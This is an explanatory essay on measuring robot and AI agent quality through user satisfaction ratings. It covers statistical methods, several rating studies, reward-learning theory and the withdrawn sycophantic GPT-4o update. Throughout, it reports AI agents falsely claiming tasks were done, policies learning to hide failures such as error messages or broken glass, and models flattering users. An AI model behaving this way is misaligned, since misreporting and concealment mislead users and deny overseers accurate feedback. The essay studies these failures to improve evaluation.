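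Tests that use only the ranks of the answers don't require choosing numbers to represent those answers. According to *Ordinal Models*, these tests underestimate the information in the data, while averages overestimate it, and the tests don't extend well to complicated designs.

Ordered models also have an advantage that matters more for robot surveys, which is that they can include raters and videos:

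P(answer is *k* or lower) = Φ(*c*ₖ − policy − rater − video),

where *c*ₖ is the cut point above answer *k*, and Φ is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below the number in brackets. Suppose a policy has a value of 0.5, the video is typical, and the cut point below the top answer is 1. A typical rater then gives the top answer with a probability of 31%. For a lenient rater with a value of 0.8 the probability is 62%, and for a strict one with −0.8 it is 10%. The model can attribute these differences to the raters instead of the robot, provided that the raters judge more than one policy.

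Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) explain how to fit ordered models with Bayesian methods in free software. Bowyer and colleagues ran simulations in which the clusters were groups of exam questions. Only a Bayesian model that included the clusters gave accurate intervals at every sample size they tried. But five raters provide very little information about how much people differ, so the model's result depends heavily on what the researcher assumed beforehand.

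### What a report needs to state

A reader can only redo these calculations if the report includes the right details:

| Detail | What to state | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | How many people, how the researchers found them, and how many ratings each person gave | The effective sample size depends on it |
| Rollouts | How many videos of each policy, and how many people rated each one | A single video can decide the result |
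| Selection rule | Who chose the videos, from how many, and whether anyone saw them first | The best of three videos will score higher than a random one |
| Wording | The exact questions, answer labels and instructions | "More satisfied" and "satisfied" are different claims |
| Answers | The number of people who chose each option, as well as the average | Readers can check whether the average hides a split |
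| Missing answers | How many ratings the researchers asked for, received and excluded, with reasons | People who drop out may be the least satisfied |

Missing answers can matter more than the confidence interval. Suppose researchers ask for 116 ratings and receive 106, of which 91 are yes. They can correctly report 86%, but the figure would be 78% if the ten missing ratings had all been no, and 87% if they had all been yes. Readers can't see this range if the report gives only the percentage.

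The most useful addition is a file with one row per rating and anonymous codes for the rater, the video and the chain of requests. Pandita and colleagues note that standard evaluations of AI models usually lack rater codes. Without them, nobody can tell whether 116 ratings came from 116 people or from five people who gave about 23 each. Recording the codes during a survey takes almost no effort, but researchers can't always reconstruct them afterwards.

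## Does a satisfied rater mean a completed task?

Even a precise satisfaction score leaves open whether the robot finished its task. A rollout gets one verdict from the rater and another from the success condition, so four combinations are possible:

| | Success condition met | Success condition not met |
|---|---|---|
| Rater satisfied | The ball lands in the bin the person asked for | The arm pushes the ball gently and achieves very little, but the person had asked for a push |
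| Rater dissatisfied | The arm repeats its old task perfectly, because the new reward code hardly differs from the old | The arm keeps reaching for an apple without lowering its gripper enough |

The first case is the ordinary one, and the other three happened in the ROSETTA study.

Averages can't show how often the two verdicts match, even when the averages are similar. Srivastava and colleagues report an average success rate of 87% and greater satisfaction after 86% of requests. If 87% of rollouts met the success condition and 86% satisfied the rater, the share that did both could be anywhere from 73%, with no rollout failing on both counts, to 86%.

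They also report that 73% of the raters' favourite policies had a success rate of at least 50%, and 66% had the highest success rate on offer. Someone picking at random from three policies would choose the most successful one about a third of the time, or a bit more often if some were tied, so raters clearly tended to prefer the more successful policies.

The other 27% and 34% probably overstate the disagreement. For some requests, perhaps no policy reached a 50% success rate. Raters also judged each policy by a single video, which could show a success even if the policy succeeds only 40% of the time.

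Luck doesn't explain the gentle push, because that policy never succeeded. The reward code set an exact point as the target because an arm usually learns to reach a point more easily than a region. However, this point was hard to reach by pushing. The code also penalised the arm for opening its gripper, which should have discouraged it from picking up the ball, but the reward for success outweighed the penalty, so the policies with high success rates picked the ball up.

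The opposite mismatch, high success rates with less satisfied raters, was common when the researchers removed language grounding, the step that interprets the person's remark. In these cases the system returned the old reward function almost unchanged. Raters were as satisfied with this version as with the full system only when they wanted the same task done better. Anyone who compared the two versions by success rate alone might have chosen the one that responded less to what users said.

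### Two explanations for a gap

When the rater is satisfied but the code records a failure, either the rater missed the failure or the code's success condition didn't match what the person wanted. If the rater missed it, the survey needs better videos. Otherwise, the researcher should correct the success condition and accept the rater's judgment.

Researchers can find out by showing the rater what they couldn't see before, such as a second camera angle or the final position of every object, and asking again. Raters who change their minds probably missed the failure. If a rater is still satisfied and the original request supports that judgement, the code is probably wrong. Someone who didn't write the code can also compare it with the request, as the robotics experts did for ROSETTA.

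In *PersonaCUABench*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) tried asking twice with computer-use agents, which operate websites on a user's behalf. They tested nine models on 74 tasks. For each task, another language model played four people, such as a retired person or a manager with a deadline. Each simulated user wrote the request in its own words, answered the agent's questions and rated the result from 1 to 5. Because the raters were simulated, the ratings show more about how such a test works than about human satisfaction.

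In 800 runs, the agent failed a task that involved taking an action, such as sending a job offer. The simulated users judged 56% of these tasks to be done. After seeing what had changed on the website, they judged only 27% to be done. These figures probably overstate how often the users missed a failure, because many had asked the agent to stop before the last step so that they could review a draft. The agent did so, but the run was recorded as a failure because the success condition required the agent to send the offer.

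Li and colleagues separate these cases for 343 runs that failed even though the same model had succeeded with the benchmark's own wording:

| Why the run failed | Runs | Judged done at first | Judged done after seeing the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent stopped where the user had asked it to | 138 | 62% | 7% |
| Any other reason | 205 | 46% | 27% |

According to these percentages, the number of runs judged done fell by about 115, and the agent had correctly stopped in about 76 of those. So roughly two-thirds of the drop did not come from missed failures. The simulated user's prompt still contained the original instruction to send the offer, and the second rating was based on that instruction instead of the user's own request. Researchers who ask real people for a second rating should show each person their own request next to the new evidence. Otherwise, the researchers may blame the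 rater for a mistake in the code.

Agents can also mislead users with what they report. In 75 of the other 205 failures, the agent's final message misstated the outcome. Simulated users rated these runs 3.47 on average and judged 55% of them done, compared with 3.13 and 41% for failures with an accurate message. A household robot that announces it has finished can mislead users in the same way, unlike a silent robot arm.

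Completing the task didn't guarantee satisfaction either. In 646 runs the agent met every requirement of the original task, yet the simulated users gave the top rating to 62.7% of these runs and a 3 or lower to 25.9%. When the request used the benchmark's own wording, the figures were 84.1% and 9.5%. The people being simulated had wishes that the fixed requirements left out.

### A panel that could not see the failures

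The most detailed evidence from human raters concerns text-based customer-service agents. In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) had three people rate the same 150 conversations, in which an agent helped a simulated customer with a retail order or a flight. An automated check measured whether the agent had completed the task, based mostly on whether the company's database ended up in the required state.

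The raters scored their satisfaction from 1 to 7. They saw the messages but not the commands that the agent sent to the database, and they didn't know the result of the check. They agreed well with each other, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.79. The published totals give these counts, with a panel rating of 5 or more counting as satisfied:

| | Task completed | Task failed | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
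| Satisfied | 17 | 23 | 57.5% |
| Not satisfied | 47 | 63 | 57.3% |

The panel's satisfaction was almost no help in predicting whether the agent completed the task. The rank correlation between satisfaction and success was −0.147, so if anything, the panel rated successful conversations slightly lower.

One customer asked the agent to change all their pending T-shirt orders to a purple one. The agent reported that both modifications were complete, and the panel gave the conversation 5.5. But one pending order never changed, and nobody could have learned this from the messages.

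The panel also rated conversations from 12 versions of the same agent, four of which the researchers had deliberately impaired. One of these could take only six steps, so every conversation ended before the task was finished. It had a success rate of zero but an average rating of 4.6, the second highest of the 12. Presumably, each message seemed helpful until the conversation stopped.

The 57.5% failure rate among satisfied customers is high mainly because these agents failed so often, so it should not be quoted as the chance that any satisfied customer has been let down. If satisfaction is uninformative, the failure rate among satisfied customers is the same as the overall failure rate, so it would be 5% for an agent that fails 5% of the time. The comparison in the table is also imprecise, because the difference between the two failure rates has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points.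 The correlation is firmer evidence. Its 95% interval runs from about −0.30 to 0.01 if the conversations are independent, which makes a useful positive relationship unlikely in this sample.

The instructions to raters matter too. Bodhwani and colleagues told them to rate "the feeling of being served, not the mechanics", and warned that an agent can feel great without solving the problem. The raters also scored how helpful the agent seemed, and those ratings predicted success no better than the satisfaction ratings did. But nobody asked the raters whether the task was complete, so we don't know how accurately they would have answered.

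The panel rated the other three crippled versions between 2.7 and 3.1, below all eight working versions. If broken agents usually got lower ratings and the overall correlation was still negative, then among the working agents, failed conversations probably got *higher* ratings than successful ones. One possible reason, which the study didn't test, is that company rules sometimes require an agent to refuse a request. The automated check counts the refusal as a success, but the customer leaves annoyed. In such cases the success condition describes what the company wants, which is another way it can differ from what the person wants.

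Bodhwani and colleagues also looked at human ratings of AI maths tutors. People had given 31 conversations at least 8 out of 10, and 12 of these contained a wrong result. In one, the problem had 11 players each pass a ball three times to every other player. The tutor correctly worked out that each player makes 30 passes, then praised 165 as the total, although 11 × 30 is 330. The conversation got 10 out of 10, even though the failure was visible in the conversation itself, unlike the one in the T-shirt order.

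### Would robot raters miss as much?

For simple physical tasks, a satisfied rater probably does mean a completed task, because the rater can see whether a ball is in a bin, whereas the *GAUGE* panel couldn't see the database. DeepMind's raters recognised successes and failures in a simulated house with close to 90% accuracy, and preference agreed with progress in 89% of RoboArena's comparisons. People's judgements of robots therefore can't be as unrelated to success as the panel's ratings were.

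A simple formula shows how much depends on visibility. Suppose an agent fails in a share *f* of rollouts, and raters notice a share *d* of the failures. They are dissatisfied with every failure they notice and treat the rest like successes. Among the rollouts that satisfy them, the share that failed is then

*f*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *fd*).

Some satisfied ratings go to failed tasks because raters don't notice the failure. If a robot fails 20% of the time and raters are satisfied unless they notice a failure, the share of satisfied ratings given to failed tasks is 20% if raters notice no failures, 11% if they notice half and 2.4% if they notice nine in ten.

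The *GAUGE* results are consistent with a *d* of about zero. For a robot sorting fruit in front of a well-placed camera, *d* might be closer to 0.9. It will be lower if the gripper hides the object or if success depends on something a video doesn't capture, such as whether the arm tightened a lid properly. It could fall to nearly zero when the owner is out and relies on the robot's own report, much like the customer with the T-shirts.

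Raters have to check for even visible failures, as the maths example shows. If a robot sorts 20 pieces of fruit and puts one in the wrong bin, a rater who is enjoying the smooth movement may not count the pieces. A video that ends too early could have the same effect as the six-step limit, because an arm carrying a ball gracefully towards a bin looks as if it is about to succeed.

### People who rate their own agents

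The *GAUGE* panel judged tasks that other people had set. Users have more reason to check the result of their own tasks, and Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2026), in *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, collected ratings from people using OpenHands, an agent that writes software. Each time the agent finished a piece of work, a prompt invited the user to rate it from one to five stars. The study covered about 15,000 users and 36,000 sessions, but users rated only 1,747 of the sessions, giving an average of 4.07 stars.

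Satisfaction correlated very weakly with uploading the code to a shared repository (0.117) and with saving a version of it (0.101). Both correlations are statistically significant, but the first corresponds to less than 1.5% of the variation in ratings. However, uploading code is a poor measure of success, because users may upload code that turns out to be broken, or be delighted with an answer that needs no upload. Chen and colleagues also read 20 sessions with low ratings and found concrete problems, such as tests that kept failing and missing software. This suggests that the low ratings didn't just reflect bad moods, but the researchers don't describe a similar check of sessions with high ratings.

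They then compared user ratings with benchmarks, which test agents automatically on fixed tasks. GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4 on six of seven benchmarks, but users rated it about 8% lower overall. When the researchers matched sessions to the type of task in each benchmark, users preferred Claude Sonnet 4 for four types and GPT-5 for three.

Chen and colleagues describe this as a negative correlation between benchmark differences and rating differences, given as −0.18 in a table and −0.11 in the text. But the seven pairs of numbers in the same table have a correlation of about +0.3. None of these values is reliably different from zero, because there are only seven pairs and some are based on as few as 35 ratings. It is safer to conclude that the model with the better benchmark results was not the one users liked more.

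### Asking about the agent and the outcome separately

An obvious remedy is to ask one question about the agent and another about the result. Hong and Potteiger (2026), in *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings*, tested whether a language model could separate the two in 8,880 customer-care conversations. Their company, Dimension Labs, supplied the software for the analysis, so it has an interest in the method. For each conversation, GPT-4.1 scored how much effort the customer had to make, their overall satisfaction, and their satisfaction with the agent, the outcome and the product. Its instructions were to judge the agent's handling separately from the underlying problem, and the outcome separately from the agent's manner.

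GPT-4.1's scores were strongly correlated with each other (0.84 to 0.94), and adding the separate scores didn't predict the customers' own ratings any better than the overall score alone. Customers whose problems get solved may like the agent more, or GPT-4.1 may have based its scores under every heading on one general impression. The study can't fully distinguish these explanations, because one model produced all the scores.

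The human panel in *GAUGE* showed a similar pattern. Its ratings of satisfaction, respect, clarity, helpfulness and willingness to return correlated with one another at 0.61 to 0.97, but none of the ratings tracked task success.

Wording separate questions about satisfaction and task completion is not enough if raters answer both from the same impression. A robot survey could show a still picture of the final scene and ask for a fact, such as "How many of the six oranges are in the left-hand bin?", before asking how satisfied the rater is. The rater then has to look at the result. Counting the oranges may change the satisfaction rating, so a researcher who wants an unprompted opinion should ask half the raters about satisfaction first.

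### Can a language model answer in the person's place?

Language models are much cheaper than human raters, and they can score the many sessions that users never rate. How closely they match people varies a lot:

| Whose ratings | Models | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| A panel of three observers reading service conversations | Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Correlations of 0.85 and 0.83 |
| Customers rating their own support chats | GPT-4.1 | Correlation of about 0.65 |
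| Software users rating their own sessions | Claude 4, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Correlations of 0.23, 0.22 and 0.14 |
| Two observers reading computer-use runs | GPT-5.6-terra, playing the user | Kappa of 0.37 and 0.44, with partial credit for near misses |

The models' predictions came closest to the ratings of the *GAUGE* panel, whose members also agreed with each other at about 0.85. These models predicted how the panel would feel as well as another human reader did. Models may predict software users' ratings so badly because those users know things that a record of the session may not contain, such as whether they needed the code. Some of the difference may also come from the age of the models and from noise, since a single star rating is less stable than a panel's combined score.

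The 0.65 correlation for support chats is based on ratings that customers gave at the end of the conversation. Hong and Potteiger report that it rises to 0.91 when they exclude sessions where the model's and customer's ratings differed by at least two points. Excluding the largest disagreements raises almost any correlation, and they acknowledge that the increase doesn't validate the method.

A model that imitates human satisfaction ratings also rates many failed conversations as satisfying. When Bodhwani and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.8 only the messages and asked it to rate the conversation as an ordinary shopper, 59.5% of the conversations it rated as satisfying had failed, about the same share as for the human panel. The same method gave Qwen3-32B, a small model, an average of 5.60 out of 7 for its service and GPT-5.4 an average of 5.56, although Qwen3-32B had completed 37% of its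 tasks in that test and GPT-5.4 had completed 77%.

Li and colleagues found something similar when they had GPT-5.6-terra, the same model that played the users, also judge the computer-use runs from outside the conversation. As an outside judge, it agreed with the two human observers better than it did as a simulated user, with kappas of 0.52 and 0.60. But it was worse at telling successful action runs from failed ones. In a random pair of one successful and one failed run, it rated the successful one higher only 56% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 62% for the simulated user and 50% for guessing. So a model's close agreement with people is not evidence that it can detect failures.

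Models can judge task completion more accurately when given better evidence and different instructions. Bodhwani and colleagues also gave models the full record, including the agent's commands, and asked them to check whether the agent had followed the rules and resolved the task. Across about 3,700 conversations, 40% of tasks failed, compared with 20% of those the model scored highly. Even so, when two agents' success rates were within 10 percentage points, the study's main model judge favoured the less successful agent 31% of the time. A robotics researcher could similarly give a model a second camera view or the object positions from the simulator. The resulting score would be a better guide to completion, but it would no longer measure people's satisfaction.

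Simulated users have a related weakness. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared 2,124 conversations between people and AI assistants with 1,856 in which a language model played the user. The two groups differed in the feedback they gave and in their awareness of false statements by the assistant. Users need that awareness to notice when an agent wrongly claims to have finished a task.

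A safer approach is to keep some human ratings and use the model to fill gaps. Chen and colleagues estimate average satisfaction as

average human rating + λ × (average model score on unrated sessions − average model score on rated sessions),

where λ sets how much weight the model gets. Suppose people give an average of 4.1, the model averages 3.4 on the same sessions and 3.2 on the unrated ones, and λ is 0.5. The estimate is 4.1 + 0.5 × (3.2 − 3.4) = 4.0. If the model is equally harsh on all sessions, its harshness cancels out.

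The benefit depends on how well the model predicts people's ratings. With many unrated sessions and a correlation of *r*, the confidence interval should shrink by about 1 − √(1 − *r*²). Chen and colleagues' best model for this purpose had a correlation of 0.29, which would narrow the interval by 4%. They report an average reduction of almost 40%, which would need a correlation of about 0.8. One possible explanation is that they trained the model on some of the ratings they later used in the estimate, which would make the model look more accurate than it is and the intervals too narrow. The method also assumes that rated and unrated sessions are alike, but in this study, users had sent noticeably more messages in the sessions they rated.

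## Does a satisfied user mean a well-served user?

A robot may complete its task and please its user, yet leave the user or someone else worse off. It might scrub a non-stick pan with steel wool, leaving it spotless but causing the coating to fail a month later. It might save its owner a walk by putting their rubbish in the bin of a neighbour, who isn't surveyed. It might wipe a chopping board with the cloth it used on raw chicken, and the owner couldn't see the contamination. Or it might wrongly agree that a shelf can hold an aquarium, which could please the owner because people like being agreed with.

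In each case, a satisfaction survey would record a good result. If a researcher only wants to describe the robot, the only harm is one misleading number. The harm is greater when a company uses the ratings to change the robot.

### When ratings shape the agent

A company can use ratings to train an agent or to choose which version to release. Either way, behaviour that raises ratings becomes more common, even if it does the user no good.

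Suppose each version's rating is the sum of its real benefit and its charm, and that the two vary independently and to the same extent. We would then expect a version rated 2 points above average to be only 1 point above average in benefit. Choosing it is still better than choosing at random. Training on the ratings can do more damage than choosing between existing versions, because it can produce new behaviour that increases charm by reducing benefit.

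*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this for *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which an agent learns from people's choices between its runs. The robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object was trained this way. Earlier theory assumed that raters see everything that happens. In the paper's model, a rater sees only part of each run, forms a belief about what probably happened, and prefers the run that seems better under that belief.

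Let *G* be the true value of a run to the rater, and *G*ₒ the value they would expect after seeing what they can see. Let *J* and *J*ₒ be the averages of these over all of a policy's runs. If a given run always looks the same to the rater, ordinary training finds the policy with the highest *J*ₒ, even if another has a higher *J*. Raters can be wrong in two directions:

overestimation error = *G*ₒ − *G* if this is positive, and otherwise 0

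underestimation error = *G* − *G*ₒ if this is positive, and otherwise 0

Lang and colleagues use these errors to define two failures, each relative to a reference policy, such as the one that is truly best:

- *Deceptive inflation*: the policy has a higher average overestimation error and a higher *J*ₒ. It looks better partly because raters overrate it more. The definition doesn't require any intention to deceive.
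- *Overjustification*: the policy has a lower average underestimation error but also a lower *J*. It gives raters a more accurate picture, at a cost that isn't worth paying. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends a whole hour with their adviser going over last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

### A robot that breaks glasses

Suppose a robot puts away clean glasses while its owner is out, and in 20% of runs it breaks one. A run without a breakage is worth 10 points to the owner. A run with a breakage is worth 4 if the robot leaves the pieces in view, and 2 if it hides them at the back of a cupboard, where somebody may cut a hand. The robot can also leave all the glasses out on the table as proof of its work, but this lowers the value of a run by half a point because the owner has to put them away.

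An owner who comes home to a clear table thinks there is a 10% chance that the cupboard contains broken glass. A clear table therefore seems worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2 points to the owner, whatever is in the cupboard.

| Policy | True value (*J*) | Apparent value (*J*ₒ) | Overestimation | Underestimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put glasses away, leave breakages in view | 8.80 | 8.16 | 0 | 0.64 |
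| Put glasses away, hide breakages | 8.40 | 9.20 | 1.44 | 0.64 |
| Leave everything on the table | 8.30 | 8.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Leave unbroken glasses on the table, hide breakages | 8.00 | 9.44 | 1.44 | 0 |

Ranking the policies by how good they look puts the best one last and the worst one first. Compared with the best policy, hiding breakages is deceptive inflation and leaving everything on the table is overjustification. The policy in the last row does both.

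A more suspicious owner wouldn't solve the problem. If the owner thinks the chance of hidden glass is below about 6%, the policy that puts glasses away and hides breakages has the highest apparent value. Between 6% and 75%, the policy in the last row does. Above 75%, the highest apparent value goes to a policy that doesn't hide breakages but leaves unbroken glasses on the table. The truly best policy doesn't get the best ratings at any level of suspicion. The owner would need to know which policy the robot was following to work out how often a clear table meant hidden glass.

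Lang and colleagues prove that if training on partial views produces a policy that isn't truly the best, and the best policy doesn't look equally good to the rater, then deceptive inflation, overjustification or both must occur. For any policy, the gap between how good it looks to the rater (*J*ₒ) and how good it is (*J*) equals average overestimation minus average underestimation. The trained policy has a higher *J*ₒ and a lower *J* than the best policy, so its gap is larger. This means that overestimation has gone up, underestimation has gone down, or both. Higher overestimation with a higher *J*ₒ is deceptive inflation, and lower underestimation with a lower *J* is overjustification.

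They tested the theory on deliberately simple simulations of a software assistant that could hide the error messages from a failed installation. The assistant learned to hide them when the simulated rater was trusting enough, at almost exactly the level of trust the theory predicted. The simulations show that the mechanism works, but not how often real raters are fooled. Most of the evidence about real people comes from chat systems.

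### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025 and started withdrawing it on 28 April. The model had become *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

Ratings contributed to this in two ways. First, the update added a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company calls this an early assessment and gives no figures, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs data contributed.

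Second, OpenAI relied on users' approval when it decided to release the update. The small number of users who had tried it seemed to like it, and the automated tests looked good. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests required before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI sided with the users and later called this the wrong decision. This is firmer evidence than the account of the training, because the company is describing its own decision rather than guessing at the cause of a model's behaviour.

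### Experiments with flattering assistants

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first measured how common sycophancy is. Across 11 language models, AI endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute. They chose only posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of them.

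They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined being the person in one of these disputes and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an assistant over eight rounds of chat. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), an earlier version that covers two of the experiments, has the detailed ratings. The table shows how answers changed with the flattering assistant, relative to the critical one:

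| Measure | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +62% and +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −28% and −21% | −10% |
| Rated quality of the replies | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the assistant's ability | +6% | +8% |
| Likelihood of using it again | +13% | +13% |

The flattering assistant would have scored higher in a satisfaction survey, although it made participants less likely to apologise to the other person in the conflict. In one experiment, telling participants that the reply came from an AI rather than a human made no significant difference to how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends.

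In the live chat, however, the researchers instructed one version of the assistant to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified and morally unacceptable, so neither was neutral. Some of the difference may therefore come from the harsh version making people feel guilty. Yet people rated its quality only about half a point lower on a seven-point scale.

The evidence of harm is stronger for the imagined conflicts, where the Reddit community had judged the person to be in the wrong. For the live chats, the researchers asked about ambiguous conflicts and nobody independent judged who was right, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The experiments also measured what people intended to do rather than what they did.

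*맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026), a Korean blog post, describes an experiment by Hall and Hart in which 438 people discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot that agreed with them, one that challenged them, or a popular one with no special instructions. People liked the agreeable chatbot more but felt they learned more from the challenging one. The popular chatbot had much the same effects as the agreeable one. This account is secondhand, and both the liking and the learning were self-reported.

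### Conversations that weaken people's judgement

The largest study of real use comes from Anthropic, which makes the AI assistant Claude. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) calls an interaction *disempowering* if it makes a person's beliefs less accurate, their value judgements less their own, or their actions less consistent with their values. For example, an assistant might confirm a user's belief that the government is persecuting them, or write every message the user sends to a partner.

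In one study, Claude models classified 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. About 1 in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. Moderate or severe potential for distortion of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software. These rates are rough. The classifier's rating was within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale had only four levels.

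Sharma and colleagues looked at how users rated such conversations in a separate sample of more than 500,000, each marked by the user with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion, and to those in which they had visibly adopted a false belief. They gave a thumbs up much less often than average to conversations in which they had acted against their own values or made judgements that weren't really theirs.

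This pattern makes sense if people give low ratings only to harm they have noticed. Someone who sends a message Claude wrote and then thinks "it wasn't me" knows that something went wrong, but someone who has just adopted a conspiracy theory feels well informed. However, the method partly explains the low ratings, because the researchers used regret as one of the signs to identify these conversations.

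The study can't show that disempowering replies caused the higher ratings, because nobody knows how the same users would have rated different replies. Cheng and colleagues' experiments partly address this problem by randomly assigning people to assistants.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a *preference model*, which predicts which reply people would prefer and supplies the reward in training. This one had learned to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. The researchers generated 32 replies to each of 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, and had the preference model choose among them. The share of disempowering choices changed little when the model had more replies to choose from. Training on ratings therefore doesn't have to make the problem worse if the reward includes more than immediate approval, but this preference model did little to reduce it either.

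### The charge of paternalism

A researcher who insists that a satisfied user was badly served needs a good reason. Otherwise, the researcher is putting their own preferences above the user's. For many household requests, such as folding towels in thirds, satisfaction is the whole point, so no expert can tell the owner that their preference is wrong.

Sharma and colleagues accept much of this. They hold that people have to discover their own values, and that an AI that substitutes its own value judgements for a user's risks disempowering them, even if the substitution is well intended. They don't count every loss of skill or decision to defer to someone else as harm. By their standard, an owner who forgets how to fold towels because the robot always does it hasn't been disempowered.

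This objection is convincing when the person knows what happened and bears the consequences. It is much weaker in the case of the glass in the cupboard, because telling the owner about the glass doesn't overrule the owner, who can still decide they don't mind. The owner's satisfaction also doesn't determine whether the robot may use the neighbour's bin.

It can also be unclear whether to go by what people say they want or by how they rate answers. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 1,396 people who had said how much seven qualities of an AI's answers mattered to them, such as being factual or safe, and then rated 29,347 answers. Features that the survey hadn't asked about, such as length and formatting, were at least as closely related to the ratings as text-based measures of the seven qualities. People may still have followed their priorities,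 because they tended to favour models that *other* participants perceived as strong on the qualities they themselves had said they cared about. The text-based measures may just have been poor. But a company that trained a model on these ratings could end up rewarding a style of answer that nobody had said they wanted.

### Asking later, asking with the facts, and counting harm

In a *delayed rating*, users judge the result after its consequences have had time to appear. The owner of the pan would give a more useful answer a month later. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement about the withdrawn update, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and said it planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

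Delaying the survey helps only if the user discovers the problem before answering. Most of the users in Sharma and colleagues' study who had acted on false beliefs still held them and expressed no regret, so asking them again might produce the same high rating. After a month, people may also have forgotten what the robot did, or be unable to tell which of its many actions caused a problem. A delayed survey should therefore describe the original request and ask about specific consequences before asking about satisfaction.

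For an *informed rating*, the researcher shows the person the relevant facts first, rather than relying on them to find out by chance. In the glass example, someone would open the cupboard before the owner answered. Lang and colleagues suggest combining a few expensive ratings of this kind with many cheap ones based on a partial view. They also suggest letting raters question the agent, though this helps only if it answers truthfully.

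It is better to compare policies using only the informed ratings, which match the true values in this example, than to average both kinds. If the owner checks a random share *c* of runs and the researcher averages all the ratings, a hidden breakage scores 9.2 × (1 − *c*) + 2*c* points on average, compared with 4 for a visible one. The hidden breakage therefore scores higher until the owner checks more than 72% of runs. Even ten random checks of a robot that hides its breakages would have an 89% chance of uncovering at least one.

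An informed rating can still miss harm that the rater doesn't care about, so researchers also need *separate measures of harm*. After the withdrawal, OpenAI began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process and committed to blocking releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even when users' reactions look good. A researcher studying a household robot could count breakages, near misses and unsafe uses of a cloth, and could ask other people affected, such as the neighbour, about harm to them.

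Somebody has to decide what counts as harm, and that decision can also be criticised as paternalistic. Publishing the harm figures next to the satisfaction score, instead of subtracting one from the other, at least lets readers apply their own standards. If 90% of owners are satisfied and 30% of neighbours have a complaint, readers can't work out either figure from a combined score of 60.
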